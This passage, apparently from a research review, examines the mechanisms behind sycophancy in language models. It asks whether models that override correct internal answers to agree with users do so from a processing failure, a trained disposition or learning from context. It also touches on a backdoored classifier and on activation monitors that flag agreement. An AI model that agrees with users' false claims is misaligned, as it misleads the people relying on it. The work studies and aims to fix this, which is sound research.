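Miscounting looks most like a processing failure, and false demonstrations fit learning from context fairly well. However, when Halawi and colleagues removed five heads from GPT-J, accuracy with correct examples fell by only about one point, less than we might expect if the model uses those heads to learn from examples. The model already knew what "positive" means, though, so it could do without the heads. A fairer test would remove the same heads when the labels are "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the model can learn only from the examples.

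The results on stated opinions fit a learned disposition and learning from context about equally well. Findings on how the opinion's source affects models point in opposite directions. Seo and colleagues found that an outside expert swayed models more than a user who wrote "I think", which fits treatment of the opinion as evidence better than a disposition to please the user. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with opinions attributed to "I" than to "they", which fits a disposition to please the user better.

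### Why no single test decides

Chen and colleagues point out that one head can have several functions, so a head that seems specific to opinions may have a more general one. Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that changes when the user states an opinion, so it can't reveal the other functions, while ablation removes them all. Their plain questions tested whether removing the heads harmed ordinary answering, but not whether the model could still use a correct suggestion.

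Pandey found much wider reuse of heads. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for judging a user's claim were also among the top heads for following an instruction to state a falsehood. In five models, some of these heads also ranked near the top when the model agreed with opinions that have no right answer, but in that case their outputs pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Finding the same heads in two situations is therefore weak evidence that they do the same thing in both.

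A format error can also be as systematic as a learned disposition. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. This mistake is stable and presumably comes from training, so someone who looked only at its regularity might call it a disposition. It has nothing to do with what someone claims, but a prompt with no speaker can't test whether a claim affects the answer.

The overriding can be both a learned disposition and a processing failure. Suppose training teaches a model to take users' claims into account, which is often useful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reaches the answer position several layers before any answer letter becomes readable there. If the opinion then steers retrieval, the model has no answer of its own at that position to compare with the user's. Training would have produced the tendency, and the order of the steps would have turned it into errors. The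 same disposition might do less harm in a model that retrieved an answer first. Preference training could also strengthen a fault that arose by accident, if the fault makes the model agree more often and raters like agreement.

### Competence and performance

A model that gives a wrong answer to a misleading prompt may still be able to answer correctly. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to language models. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he still has that ability even if he makes mistakes in a badly lit room.

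One proposal is that a model can do X if, under some conditions, such as a particular style of prompt, it reliably does X whenever it "tries". Here, "tries" means only that aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, not that the model has a will. The test is to change the input and see whether the output responds as it should. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

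Suppose a user wrongly suggests B. We rewrite the question so that a different option is right, and the model still answers B. We then change the suggestion to A, and the model answers A. The model seems more likely to be agreeing with the user than trying to answer the question, so on Harding and Sharadin's account we should exclude these answers when we judge its ability.

Real cases are probably less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as flipped if any of three wrong suggestions changed it, so a model might accept one suggestion but reject another on the same question. Its answer would then depend on both the question and which wrong answer the user suggested.

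The test also can't distinguish between the three accounts. A model that agrees because training rewarded agreement and one that treats the user as a good source could respond identically to these changes. Llama-3.2-1B fails the test for trying to count because its answer doesn't change with the number of apples, but a model with a broken counting mechanism would fail in the same way. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't show what best explains an output, and suggest that researchers may have to intervene on the model's internal representations.

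Experiments could at least test correct guidance as well as wrong guidance. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, scores each task with no help, with correct answers to the steps the task depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps. It treats the score with correct help as the model's capability on the task itself, and the score with wrong help as its resilience. The user opinions in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues were always wrong, and so were the claims in Sun and colleagues' factual passages. Without matching correct ones, we can't tell how much useful guidance a more resistant model would reject.

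### Did the model choose to withhold the answer?

A network can reach the right answer in its middle layers and then give a wrong one without withholding anything. Kaya and colleagues' backdoored image classifier did this on most of the altered images, and few people would conclude that it had decided to hide the right labels.

A language model withholds an answer, in any interesting sense, only if its later components respond to the answer being right. The late head in the invented example might not do this. It could raise the wrong label's logit by the same amount even if the right label had never been ahead. Researchers could test real heads by changing the answer in the middle layers and checking whether the heads' outputs change too.

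Even when a head directly suppresses the right answer, this is not necessarily concealment. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with sums that were always one too high, one head lowered the logit of the ordinary total. Since the examples called for the next number up, lowering that logit was part of computing the answer that seemed to fit the prompt.

The title of Pandey's paper says that models know they are wrong, but the paper defines "lying" as a measurable difference in activations and makes no claim about intent. From the same measurements, Pandey describes sycophancy both as a routing failure, which suggests a fault, and as an error that the model registers and then overrides, which suggests a habit. In Gemma-2-2B, the heads that respond to false statements normally help the model disagree, which is the opposite of concealing what it has detected.

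### What the answer means for repair

The right fix depends on which account is true. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. If the overriding is a processing failure, the capability may well be latent, and a simple change can help, as adding commas does when Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples.

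Whether this is a repair or a workaround depends on what we mean by an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires a capability to survive small changes in the prompt, so a model that counts only when there are commas would not qualify. Harding and Sharadin require only that the model reliably succeed, when it tries, under some set of conditions. This weaker standard may be enough for a developer who controls the format of every prompt, but it is less useful if users can type their lists however they like.

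If preference training produced a disposition to agree, a correction to one component may not last, because the next round of training could reward agreement again. The developer would need to change what the training rewards, as Pandey did when training two models against sycophancy.

If the cause is learning from context, it makes more sense to repair the input than to weaken the mechanism, which could make the model worse at accepting corrections and following unusual instructions. A developer could check examples before they enter the prompt, or mark which passages come from trusted sources. Instruction tuning and symbol tuning show that training can shift the balance between context and prior knowledge in either direction, but no single balance suits every prompt. A user who deliberately swaps two labels wants the model to follow the examples, while a programmer whose file contains insecure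 code probably doesn't want the model to imitate it.

A reliable error signal would be useful under any of these accounts, because a monitor could flag answers in which the model agrees with a user while the signal is active. Pandey estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with few false alarms. Probes trained on users' claims and tested on true and false statements reached 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
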